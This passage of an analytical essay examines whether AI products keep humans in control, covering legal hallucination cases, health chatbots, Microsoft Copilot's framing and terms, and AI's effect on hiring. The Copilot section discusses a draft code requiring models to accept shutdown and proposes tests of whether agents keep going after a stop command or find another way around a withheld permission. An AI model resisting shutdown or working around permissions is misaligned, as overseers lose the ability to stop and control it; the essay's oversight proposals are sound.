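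None of these counts gives a failure rate, because nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings. That total could be very large. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara, California. The same researchers found that a detector could flag from 10% to 98% of one set of complaints, depending on its settings. Charlotin has logged about 1,390 cases for 2026 so far. That would be 1.4% of AI-assisted filings if there were 100,000 of them in that time, or 0.014% if there were ten million.

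The count of failures is also incomplete. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which the court discussed the AI use more than in passing, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That is closer to a real rate, but it measures the tools' errors before a lawyer has had the chance to catch them.

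The trend is hard to interpret too. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. However, the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, by which time it held only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. And if better models do explain the decline, it isn't evidence of better checking, because lawyers may be checking as little as before and getting caught less often.

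### Products for health questions

Developers have meanwhile built products for the questions that their terms treat cautiously. According to Sacra's *OpenAI Isolates Health Chats*, ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. They can then ask ChatGPT to explain a test result or help them prepare for an appointment, in chats kept separate from their everyday ones. In the process Sacra describes, no clinician reads the answer before the user does.

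Microsoft has put more effort into sources and referrals. Copilot's health answers link to their sources, and some appear beside cards written by experts at organisations such as Harvard Health. In the US, Copilot also searches doctor directories to help users find a doctor and book an appointment. For many patients, seeing a doctor soon may matter more than having one approve a chat message. But users can ignore the booking link, and offering it doesn't mean a doctor has checked Copilot's answer.

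These products fit how people already use chatbots, but they don't extend the professional check to consumers. OpenAI's licence rule applies only to its customers. A start-up that used OpenAI's models to read people's medical records and explain their results would have to consider whether it was giving licensed advice, and involve a professional if so. OpenAI can offer a similar service without its usage policy requiring it to do either, although the law might.

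Anthropic's policy treats interpreting someone's test results to provide a diagnosis as high-risk, but not helping them understand a diagnosis from a qualified person. This distinction is hard to make for products like these because the same answer could be high-risk or not depending on whether the patient has already spoken to a doctor, and the model may not have that information.

There is some reason to want a professional to check AI health advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* cites a structured test in which ChatGPT Health treated 52% of emergency cases as less urgent than they were. Most health questions aren't emergencies, so this doesn't mean half of its everyday answers are dangerous. In the paper's own sample of real conversations, about one in five were rated high-risk. But the responses were rated in isolation, and a reply that seems alarming alone may be reasonable in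 context.

Developers can build a doctor's supervision into a medical chatbot. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes a trial at Alan, a health insurer with a medical chat service, in which a doctor monitored patients' conversations with an AI called Mo. Of the 474 patients offered Mo, 340 chose to use it and 298 completed their conversations. Mo also classed 640 other conversations as out of scope, some because the patient showed signs of mental distress and needed a human. Doctors can monitor a few hundred conversations this way, but they cannot monitor the conversations of 200 million people a week.

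Businesses are still obliged to have a professional check, but for consumers a disclaimer has mostly replaced it. Bloomberg Government described disclaimers about legal advice as a way for developers to shift liability. That doesn't make the warnings insincere, but they could limit a company's liability even if no user ever consulted a professional.

### General information, and nobody else to ask

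Developers reply that ChatGPT and its rivals mostly help people understand information, which is different from giving tailored advice. Singhal made this argument in 2025, saying that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would remain a great resource for understanding health and legal information. The distinction is reasonable in itself, since we don't expect a doctor to supervise everyone who reads a medical encyclopaedia.

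The professional check is harder to maintain when users supply their own details. In its January report, OpenAI describes Ayrin Santoso, who lives in San Francisco and whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost some of her vision. Santoso entered the symptoms and the advice the family had already received, and ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. Her mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. The answer was useful because it was specific to her mother's symptoms, but no professional had reviewed it first. OpenAI chose this example, and mistaken reassurance in the same situation could have been disastrous.

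The other reply is that many users have no professional to ask. Hicks makes the same point about people who represent themselves in court, often because they can't get a lawyer. This argument is stronger than some of the numbers OpenAI offers for it. OpenAI found that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But 62.5% would fall outside those nine hours even if conversations were spread evenly around the clock. People sleep for much of the other 15 hours, so evenings must still be fairly busy.

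OpenAI also reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from US "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so one of the two figures may be mislabelled. In 37 states, under 1% of health messages came from such places. However, people who live near a hospital may still be unable to afford it or get an appointment.

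The two replies are hard to reconcile. ChatGPT can't do much to replace a missing doctor by giving only general information, and if it does replace one, it is giving the tailored advice that, according to the first reply, it doesn't give. The access argument is a good reason not to require review for individuals, since someone who can't see a doctor until Monday would otherwise get no answer. But it assumes that no professional is available, so it can't also support the expectation that a professional will check.

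### Finding out whether anyone checks

Until November 2022, developers had to register their applications with OpenAI, which made it easier for the company to know which customers were giving medical or legal advice. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring for policy violations. Monitoring can detect a request for a diagnosis, but it can't show whether a doctor later read the answer in the customer's own software.

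Businesses could supply that evidence by reporting what share of their high-risk recommendations a qualified person opened before delivery, and how often that person changed or rejected one. A high approval rate would be as ambiguous as it is for Claude Code's prompts. A much better test would be to plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the reviewers caught.

Researchers could draw a random sample of court filings and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. If they also found out which filings involved AI and which parties had lawyers, they could calculate the failure rate that Charlotin's database can't provide. Free Law Project, the organisation that published Hicks's article, already builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records, so the lookups needn't be expensive.

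OpenAI could survey a random sample of users a week or two after they ask about their own symptoms, to find out whether they acted on the answer and whether they spoke to a clinician first. In January it said people use ChatGPT for "generating drafts they can verify", but it didn't report how many people verify them.

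## Microsoft Copilot: the assistant that was not to be an autopilot

The name Copilot expresses Microsoft's stated intention. For years, the company's executives explained that a copilot helps a pilot who remains in charge. Microsoft has since given the name to products that do far more on their own, while most of the published usage data still come from the chat interface.

### From pair programmer to agents with managers

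The name "Copilot" comes from GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft's code-hosting company GitHub launched in June 2021 as "your AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people share a screen, and one writes code while the other reviews it. The first GitHub Copilot suggested code as the programmer typed, and the programmer accepted each suggestion or kept typing, so the description fitted the product well.

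In May 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI in general, telling TIME that it was "moving from being autopilot to being a copilot". By autopilot he meant the older AI behind news feeds and search results. Synthedia's *Satya Nadella Says We are Moving from the AI Autopilot to Copilot* quotes him telling CNBC that "humans are in the loop" with the newer kind. Comparing a chatbot with a news feed sets a low standard for human control, because a chatbot that waits for a question will nearly always seem easier to control.

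That September, Microsoft announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, would go on sale to its biggest customers on 1 November. Fortune (2023) gave the price as $30 per user per month. On the day of the announcement, executives told a panel that the product wouldn't take people's jobs and warned against relying on it too much, according to a Verge report that TechYes reposted. In November, Nadella declared "We are the Copilot company" and predicted a Copilot for everyone (Mackie, 2023, *Nadella Ignite Keynote Lays Out Copilot AI Vision with Partner Support*).

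He stated this most clearly in a December interview carried by Michigan Public (2023). He said the "one big design decision" was to think of the product "as a copilot, not as an autopilot", with the human in control. He used it himself to write first drafts of memos and emails. As a forecast, this implies that people will direct the work and treat the output as a draft.

Microsoft's language changed in 2025. In April, its annual Work Trend Index introduced the term "agent boss" for a worker who builds, delegates to and manages agents. In May, GitHub added a coding agent that takes an assigned task, works on it in the background and submits the result. The programmer still reviews the code, but at the end of the task instead of line by line.

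In 2023, Nadella meant the user to be in control, but by June 2026 that had changed too. Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) presented Agent 365 as a "control plane", a central place to observe, govern and manage agents. Microsoft wrote that this kind of oversight "puts the business in control of the outcomes". An administrator with a console can set limits for hundreds of agents and notice when one fails, but is unlikely to read the individual memos they send.

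Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot* (2026) documents an early preview, introduced in October 2026, that lets people ask Copilot in ordinary language to modify or delete data in Business Central, the company's business management software. Deleting records is harder to treat as a first draft to be revised than writing a memo is. On 28 October, Microsoft (2026) also renamed the GitHub Copilot harness in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as the Microsoft Copilot harness. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps, so a name first used for a pair programmer now also covers general software for running office agents.

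### The user's goal and the AI's action

Microsoft's researchers have published three large usage studies. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers the free chatbot then called Bing Copilot. Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied its consumer successor. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use at work.

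| Study | Period | Sample | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlinson and colleagues | January–September 2024 | About 200,000 US conversations, half of them chosen because a user had rated a reply | Other countries |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | January–September 2025 | 37.5 million conversations | Business and school accounts |
| Counts and colleagues | June–September 2025 and February 2026 | About 5.5 million sessions | Use inside documents and emails, schools, and data that must stay in the EU |

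Tomlinson and colleagues came closest to testing the idea of a copilot, because they separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. They used a model to match each conversation to every relevant activity on a list of 332 in O\*NET, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. If someone asks how to clear a paper jam, for example, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and Copilot's action is to teach someone how to use it.

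In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap at all. In 96%, more activities appeared on only one side than on both. The AI typically explained, advised and provided information, which fits the image of an assistant.

The 40% figure comes from comparing the kind of work the user wants done with the kind the AI does, so it doesn't show how often people stayed in charge. Anthropic's automation measure is different because it concerns how much of a task the user hands over. When someone asks for an edited letter and then rewrites half of it, the user's goal and the AI's action overlap. They may not overlap at all when someone asks which tax form to file and follows the answer without checking it, even though this person has exercised less judgement than the letter writer.

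The labels are also rough. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, agreement was about 0.51 among human reviewers and 0.40 between the reviewers and the model. Many of the activities have blurred boundaries, so there is often no right answer.

Tomlinson and colleagues then used the labels to calculate an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. They ignored any activity that made up less than 0.05% of usage. For each remaining activity in an occupation, they multiplied three numbers: how often Copilot completed the user's task, how often it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity, and how important the activity is to the occupation. They added up the results separately for user goals and for AI actions, then averaged the two totals to get the occupation's score.

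A job might consist equally of writing reports and stacking shelves. If Copilot completes 80% of report-writing requests and has at least moderate scope in 60%, the job scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.24, on the user's side, because shelf-stacking adds nothing. This doesn't mean that AI can do 24% of the job. The scores depend heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, so they are more useful for comparing occupations than as percentages.

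### How a usage study became a list of doomed jobs

Interpreters and historians scored highest in the version published in July 2025, and dredge operators were among the lowest. Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) printed the top 40 and opened with "RIP for journalists". Futurism paired the study with a chief executive's remark that he had already laid off employees because of AI.

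Windows Central wrongly explained the score as how often people in each profession used AI. Tomlinson and colleagues didn't know what any user did for a living, and Microsoft later wrote that it was nearly impossible to tell work from leisure in these conversations. A teenager asking about the Roman Empire could raise the score for historians. This probably helps to explain why historians came second, even though the profession has only about 3,000 members in the US.

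The researchers were also cautious because, even if AI performs a task, the effect on employment depends on what businesses do next. They give the example of the cash machine, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

In August 2025 the researchers stressed in a reply, Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*, that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated". The paper's subtitle has also changed, from measuring the "occupational implications" of generative AI to measuring its "applicability" to occupations. The correction matters beyond press coverage because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun to use the study's scores in its own categories of AI exposure.

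The press misread the study, but the study gives little reassurance either. Tomlinson told Fortune that it highlighted where AI might change how work is done, "not take away or replace jobs". That accurately describes what the team measured, but as a prediction it would have no more support than the headlines, since the researchers accept that their method is unlikely to settle the question. Gizmodo noted that Microsoft had an obvious interest in playing down the disruption.

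### A work aid by day

In the consumer study, Copilot use varied by device and time. On computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" as the top topic between 8am and 5pm. On phones, health led throughout the day, and "Work and Career" was not among the leading combinations of topic and purpose. People asked more about programming than games on weekdays, and more about games at weekends. Questions about religion and philosophy ranked higher at night. Costa-Gomes and colleagues described Copilot as "a work aid at their desks and a companion on their phones".

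Programming was much more common in January than in September, while society, culture and history rose in the rankings. Costa-Gomes and colleagues attributed this partly to newer users with less technical interests. Like OpenAI's topic labels, these rankings don't show whether the user or Copilot was in charge.

### Copilot at the office

Counts and colleagues estimate that people use Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for work 82% to 89% of the time. They contrast this with 27% for ChatGPT, but that figure covers only consumer accounts, so part of the gap comes from comparing a product employers provide with one people choose themselves.

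Well over 90% of Counts and colleagues' sample dates from the summer of 2025, and they used it only to look for trends. Between June and September, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of the total, requests to refine existing text rose from under 22% to 28.5%, and requests to generate new text stayed level. They took this shift as a sign that people were starting to use Copilot as a "working collaborator". That may be right, but requests to refine text also include ones like "fix the grammar in this", which involve very little collaboration.

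Their main results come from February 2026, when they applied the earlier distinction between goals and actions to 105,000 conversations. They describe Copilot's role as generally "assistive", because users bring tasks and Copilot mostly responds with advice, help and explanations. The most common activity, editing written material, doesn't fit that description well. It made up 22% of user goals and 16% of Copilot's actions, so in much of this work Copilot was doing the editing itself. That counts as assistance in Nadella's sense if the user treats the edited text as a draft, but the study has no data on whether users do.

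*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that compared workers who received a Copilot licence with a control group. It used records of their activity in Microsoft's software, which show what people did outside the chat. Licences made no statistically significant difference to the number of Teams meetings people attended or the total time they spent in them, but people with licences were more likely to join meetings late and leave early.

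Copilot can summarise a meeting, so some people may have relied on it for the parts they missed. That would be a small case of the autopilot that Microsoft said it wasn't building. Dillon and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that Copilot makes meetings more efficient and so gives people time back at the end. This would explain why people left early better than why they arrived late. The effects also differed by employer. At six firms, average meeting time rose significantly, by 26 minutes a week, or 13%.

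Use also varied between firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI (2025)*, an analysis of the same kind of experiment, examined whether people used Copilot more when more of their coworkers had licences. The relationship was positive in each version of the analysis that included it, but statistically significant in only one. People who already spent more time in Teams meetings and in Word tended to use Copilot more. Existing habits seem to have mattered at least as much as any description of the product.

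Nadella's other forecast, a Copilot for everyone, is easier to check. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, reported that 15 million of 450 million commercial subscribers, about one in 30, had a paid Copilot seat in January 2026. The figure excludes subscribers who use Copilot Chat without a paid licence.

For chat, then, the idea of a copilot has held up reasonably well. But anyone who knew that a chatbot responds only after the user sends a message could have predicted this. These three studies cover only chatbots, so they don't show whether people stay in charge of agents that edit records or work in the background, which is a harder test.

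### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's lawyers described Copilot differently than its executives did. In the consumer terms that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. The terms require users to check information before acting on it, hold them "solely responsible" for any action they ask Copilot to take, and limit them to "personal use".

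But in Microsoft's own data for the nine months to September 2025, advice was the second most common purpose of consumer conversations, and entertainment wasn't in the top five. Work was the leading topic on computers during office hours, though some of those conversations may have been about finding a job, which is arguably personal use. In December, Costa-Gomes and colleagues wrote that people increasingly viewed Copilot as "a reliable source of advice". They inferred this trust from the rankings and didn't measure it. They also presented it as good news, although the terms warned against such reliance.

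The clause caused some embarrassment when users noticed it in April 2026. Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all use cases, and confirmed in IT Pro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* that the wording needed updating. Few developers have admitted so plainly that a statement about a product's purpose didn't match its use. Microsoft revised its general Services Agreement with effect from 30 September, but Copilot's own terms override it where the two conflict, so only a change to Copilot's terms would remove the clause.

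Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* pointed out that the clause doesn't apply to businesses, which pay $30 a month for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's terms exclude that product unless a particular app says otherwise, so the contradiction is smaller than it first appears. But Microsoft gave its consumer and business products the same name, and a person could reasonably expect the Copilot at home to be as dependable as the one at work.

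The instruction to check everything is consistent with the idea of a copilot, since a pilot is supposed to watch the instruments. But Nadella presented human control as something Microsoft had designed into the product, while the terms make it the user's duty and leave the user to bear the consequences of not checking.

### A code for models, and a way to stop them

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and invited comments. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must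 accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

This promise is more exact than "copilot" because it specifies what should happen when two aims conflict. It does not yet describe any product, because Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the document should guide model development from 2027.

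The code also doesn't cover all the models that Copilot products use. Hennis (2026) noted in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that it applies to Microsoft's own models but not to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft AI lists one of its own models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, as built into GitHub Copilot, so a programmer could switch within the same window between a model that the code covers and one that it doesn't.

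Nadella made a broader argument the following month, urging companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). He argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. In 2023 he had described control as a feature of Copilot's design, but now he was asking customers to prepare for models that might not behave as designed.

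Current usage reports wouldn't show whether Microsoft's products match either statement. Microsoft's (2025) Copilot Chat report for administrators lists the number of prompts and active days and the date of last activity. An employer can see from it that someone used Copilot on 12 days last month, but not whether that person ever rejected or stopped anything.

Logs of agents' actions would be more useful. Suppose an agent is deleting 500 duplicate customer records and a manager tells it to stop after 40. The log should show when the manager gave the command, how many more records the agent deleted before it halted, and whether anyone could restore them. Microsoft could then report the typical delay across many such cases and how often an agent carried on.

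A low number of stops would be as ambiguous as the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Companies could learn more from drills in which they give an agent a harmless task it should not finish and record whether anyone intervenes. To test the rule about failing, they could withhold a permission the task requires and count how often the agent reports the problem instead of looking for another way to get access.

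The code's narrow scope could make its effect easier to measure. Once Microsoft trains models on the code, it could give the same tasks to those models and to the others in Copilot, and publish both sets of results. If the models trained on the code stopped no sooner than the others and worked around the rules just as often, the code would have made little difference to how Copilot behaves.

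## Employers: more output and fewer hires

In 2023, Microsoft's executives said that Copilot wouldn't take people's jobs. Testing that promise requires evidence from employers, payrolls and surveys. Usage data isn't enough, because a company decides how many people to hire by comparing the work it expects with what its present staff can do, and conversation logs record neither. So far, the evidence mostly shows companies keeping their current staff and hiring fewer new people, which neither "helping people" nor "replacing them" describes well.

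### How a helpful tool can reduce hiring

Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers who each settle 20 claims a day. It gives them an AI assistant that drafts letters and looks up policy wording. The handlers exchange several messages with it, correct its drafts and make every decision themselves, so Anthropic's classifier would label nearly all their conversations as augmentation. Each handler now settles 25 claims a day, so eight people can settle the insurer's 200 daily claims, and when two handlers retire it doesn't replace them.

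The number of people an insurer needs to settle claims is the number of claims divided by the number each person can settle. If AI lets each person settle more, the insurer needs fewer people unless the number of claims rises by at least the same proportion.

| Claims a day | Handlers needed without the tool | Handlers needed with the tool | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 8 | Leaves two jobs unfilled |
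| 250 | 13 | 10 | Hires nobody, instead of three people |
| 300 | 15 | 12 | Hires two people instead of five |

Nobody loses a job in any of these cases. In the last one, the insurer is growing but still hires fewer people than it would have without the tool. The tool adds jobs only if it brings in enough business the insurer wouldn't otherwise have had, as cash machines did for bank branches.

Automated use can also lead to hiring. A small manufacturer that has Claude translate all its manuals on its own may start selling abroad and need more sales staff. So the split between augmentation and automation at a single company is weak evidence of how AI affects jobs there. It could still be useful evidence across whole occupations if automated use tends to remove the tasks that employers hire beginners to do.

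News coverage has often skipped this step. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) treated the high automated share of Claude's API use as evidence about employment. It also reported that three-quarters of companies delegated whole tasks to Claude, although the figure was a share of API use.

### What Anthropic's customers said

*Working with AI*, by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (Anthropic, November 2026), draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. (Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot has the same title.) The companies included law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers, trucking companies and AI start-ups, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. The researchers deliberately chose a varied set of companies, so the results can't be used to estimate rates for the US economy.

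Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that 55% of the uses of AI with a clear benefit raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% benefited employees directly. Only 1% gave employees more rest. The 7% and 1% figures may be too low, because some employees hid what they gained. At one company, an executive found that AI was saving staff ten hours a week, which they wouldn't disclose because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

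Faisal presented the large share for output under the heading "More output, not fewer people", but the difference between raising output and cutting costs depends on what a company does with the time it saves. The insurer's assistant would count as raising output if claims rose to 250 a day and as cutting costs if they stayed at 200. In both cases the insurer hires fewer people than it would have without the assistant.

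In interviews, about two-thirds of the companies (roughly 39 of 58) reported hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs unfilled after people resigned.

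One company introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing and defending such queries. The company saves a salary now but may be short of experienced analysts in ten years, and that shortage would not appear in usage data or this year's accounts.

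The low number of layoffs also excludes people at outside firms who lose their jobs when a company ends a contract. According to Huxiu, nine companies had cut back on outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Faisal reports that contractors abroad were particularly affected. More than four times as many companies cut outsourcing as eliminated positions.

Some of the reductions in hiring may mean fewer lost jobs than they suggest. One start-up said it would need four times its present staff without AI, but it may never have been able to pay that many people. In that case, the company would not exist without AI. A few companies said AI had led them to hire more.

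The interviews have other weaknesses as evidence about jobs. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so companies that tried Claude and gave up are missing. The two-thirds figure is a share of companies, so a start-up with 20 staff counts as much as a manufacturer with 20,000. To say that a company is "hiring less because of AI", an interviewee also has to know how many people it would have hired without AI. Managers who also face high borrowing costs or weak sales can't easily separate the causes, and AI is a more flattering reason than weak sales. Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census" and notes that it agrees with ServiceNow's finance chief, who told investors in October that efficiency gains were letting the company hire fewer people.

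Even with these doubts, the gap between 39 companies and two is too large to be explained by careless wording. Developers' promise to help people instead of replacing them held up fairly well for these companies' existing employees, but it didn't cover applicants, who were affected most.

The study recommended that employers reorganise work around AI. Some companies had given one person a whole process to run, and others had moved staff to work that models couldn't do, such as reviewing code or making sales judgements. Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI's first drafts together, so that juniors still learn from someone experienced. This is close to what developers mean by collaboration, but employers had to arrange it themselves because buying the product wasn't enough.

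### Anthropic as an employer

Anthropic has studied its own staff twice, so what employees said about collaboration can be compared with the company's later hiring. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

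Some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean handing over work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look. In the interviews, respondents described going back and forth with Claude and checking its output, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. These accounts support Anthropic's description of Claude as a "constant collaborator".

The productivity figure is weaker because people judge their own speed poorly. Anthropic itself cited research by METR, an AI research non-profit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. The staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as tidying old code or building small dashboards, would not have been done without Claude, so it didn't take work away from colleagues.

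When Anthropic published that study in December 2025, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the company would go on needing junior engineers, although the interviews contained some warnings. One employee said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often", and others wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of a job. Ten months later, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. According to the figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires after early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Job advertisements for juniors had fallen especially sharply since December 2025.

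The first study was right about August 2025, when staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Later models could do more. But the low share of fully delegated work poorly predicted junior hiring even a few months ahead. That makes sense if a senior engineer who checks everything Claude writes can still produce as much as a senior and a junior engineer used to produce together.

These figures are shares, though, and Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce, according to ifeng's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026). If a company of 1,000 people grew to 3,000 with those proportions, its junior technical staff would increase from about 128 to 235. Anthropic therefore probably employs more junior technical people than it did in early 2025. Whether it hires fewer of them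 each year depends on total technical hiring, since 9% of 300 hires and 27% of 100 hires are both 27 people. The drop in advertisements suggests that junior hiring did fall, at least from December.

The change could also have causes other than AI. A company that has become famous and valuable can attract experienced engineers who wouldn't have applied two years earlier. Wilmers and colleagues have some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the change. The number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work, and in April 2026 about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI, as Wallstreetcn reports. The managers' answers are more direct evidence of AI's effect than the hiring trend, but most managers in both groups did not report such a cut.

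### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Both figures exclude agents that run entirely by themselves. Wallstreetcn reports that agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026, counting interactive and autonomous agents together, but the Guardian's account of the study gives May.

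An hour of agent work doesn't necessarily replace an hour of human work, because one engineer can run several agents at once and some of what the agents do is tidying that nobody would have paid a person to do. Still, output rose, with commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer reaching 5.1 times their December 2025 level and sales staff each closing more deals. Anthropic conceded that more code doesn't always mean better code or more revenue, though it had found no sign of declining quality.

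Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agents by comparing 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose considerably after they started. Coworkers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code people had written. Because the study followed the same people over time, the rise can't be explained by adopters always having been more productive. But engineers may have taken up agents just as they began a project with a lot of code to write, and the researchers acknowledged that adoption was not random.

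The study offers more evidence about human oversight than about productivity. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week (20 hours out of 40) to read everything their agents produced. Staff spent about 22% of their time, or about nine hours a week, managing agents, up from 10%. The two figures cover different groups of staff, but people are clearly not reading everything. Instead, they have turned to "meta-work" (the study's term), such as building tools that show what the agents are doing.

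In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers described checking Claude's work as a normal part of using it. A year later, many staff could no longer check all of it, even though they know Claude better than almost anyone. One engineer compared the job to looking after children who all want attention at once. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before.

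Anthropic's study describes human attention as the bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a software engineer's commentary (Hochstein, 2026), observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If keeping them busy doesn't matter, it isn't a problem for an agent to wait an hour for someone to read its work carefully, but calling the wait a bottleneck makes careful reading look like something to reduce.

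Hiring managers responded by putting more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out tasks. People usually acquire autonomy and judgement in their first few years of work, so the new criteria favour experienced applicants even if no manager intends to exclude juniors.

### Doubts about the staff study

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises what outside researchers told the Guardian about the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had assessed its findings. Anthropic was then expected to list on the stock market as early as November. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to move software work to AI while hiring fewer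 beginners, and found the talk of a human "bottleneck" strange.

Posada's point about motive is fair. A company that sells agents gains from showing that they multiply output, and in January Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had already noted Anthropic's interest in making its technology look revolutionary. That motive is a good reason to distrust the choice of agent hours as a headline figure, since the number is enormous and hard to interpret. It is a weaker reason to distrust the junior hiring figures, because they attract criticism as well as investment, and former employees and rival recruiters could contradict them if they were badly wrong.

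The Guardian also wrote that Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs had not come true, though the period he gave runs to 2030.

Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University raised a different objection. His research, now in peer review, found that conditions in the job markets most exposed to AI had deteriorated before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He suggested that companies may be shedding people they hired during the pandemic. He also mentioned "AI-washing", in which managers credit AI for cuts they might have made anyway. This could affect Anthropic's customer interviews too, since nobody checked the companies' explanations against their accounts.

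### Looking for the effect in national data

Hiring at one company, or even at 58, can't show whether beginners are finding work elsewhere, so researchers compare occupations in which people use AI a lot with occupations in which they don't. Anthropic's comparison, by Massenkoff and McCrory, uses a measure called observed exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that people do with AI, according to usage data.

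The exposure measure counts an O*NET task as covered if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use gets full weight and collaborative use gets half. An occupation's exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. If a clerk spends half the week on a task that people fully automate with Claude, a fifth on one they do in collaboration with it, and the rest on tasks that don't appear in the logs, the exposure is 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.5), or 60%.

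Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%, while about 30% of workers have none. Across computing and mathematical occupations, Claude covers 33% of tasks, although a language model could in theory speed up 94%.

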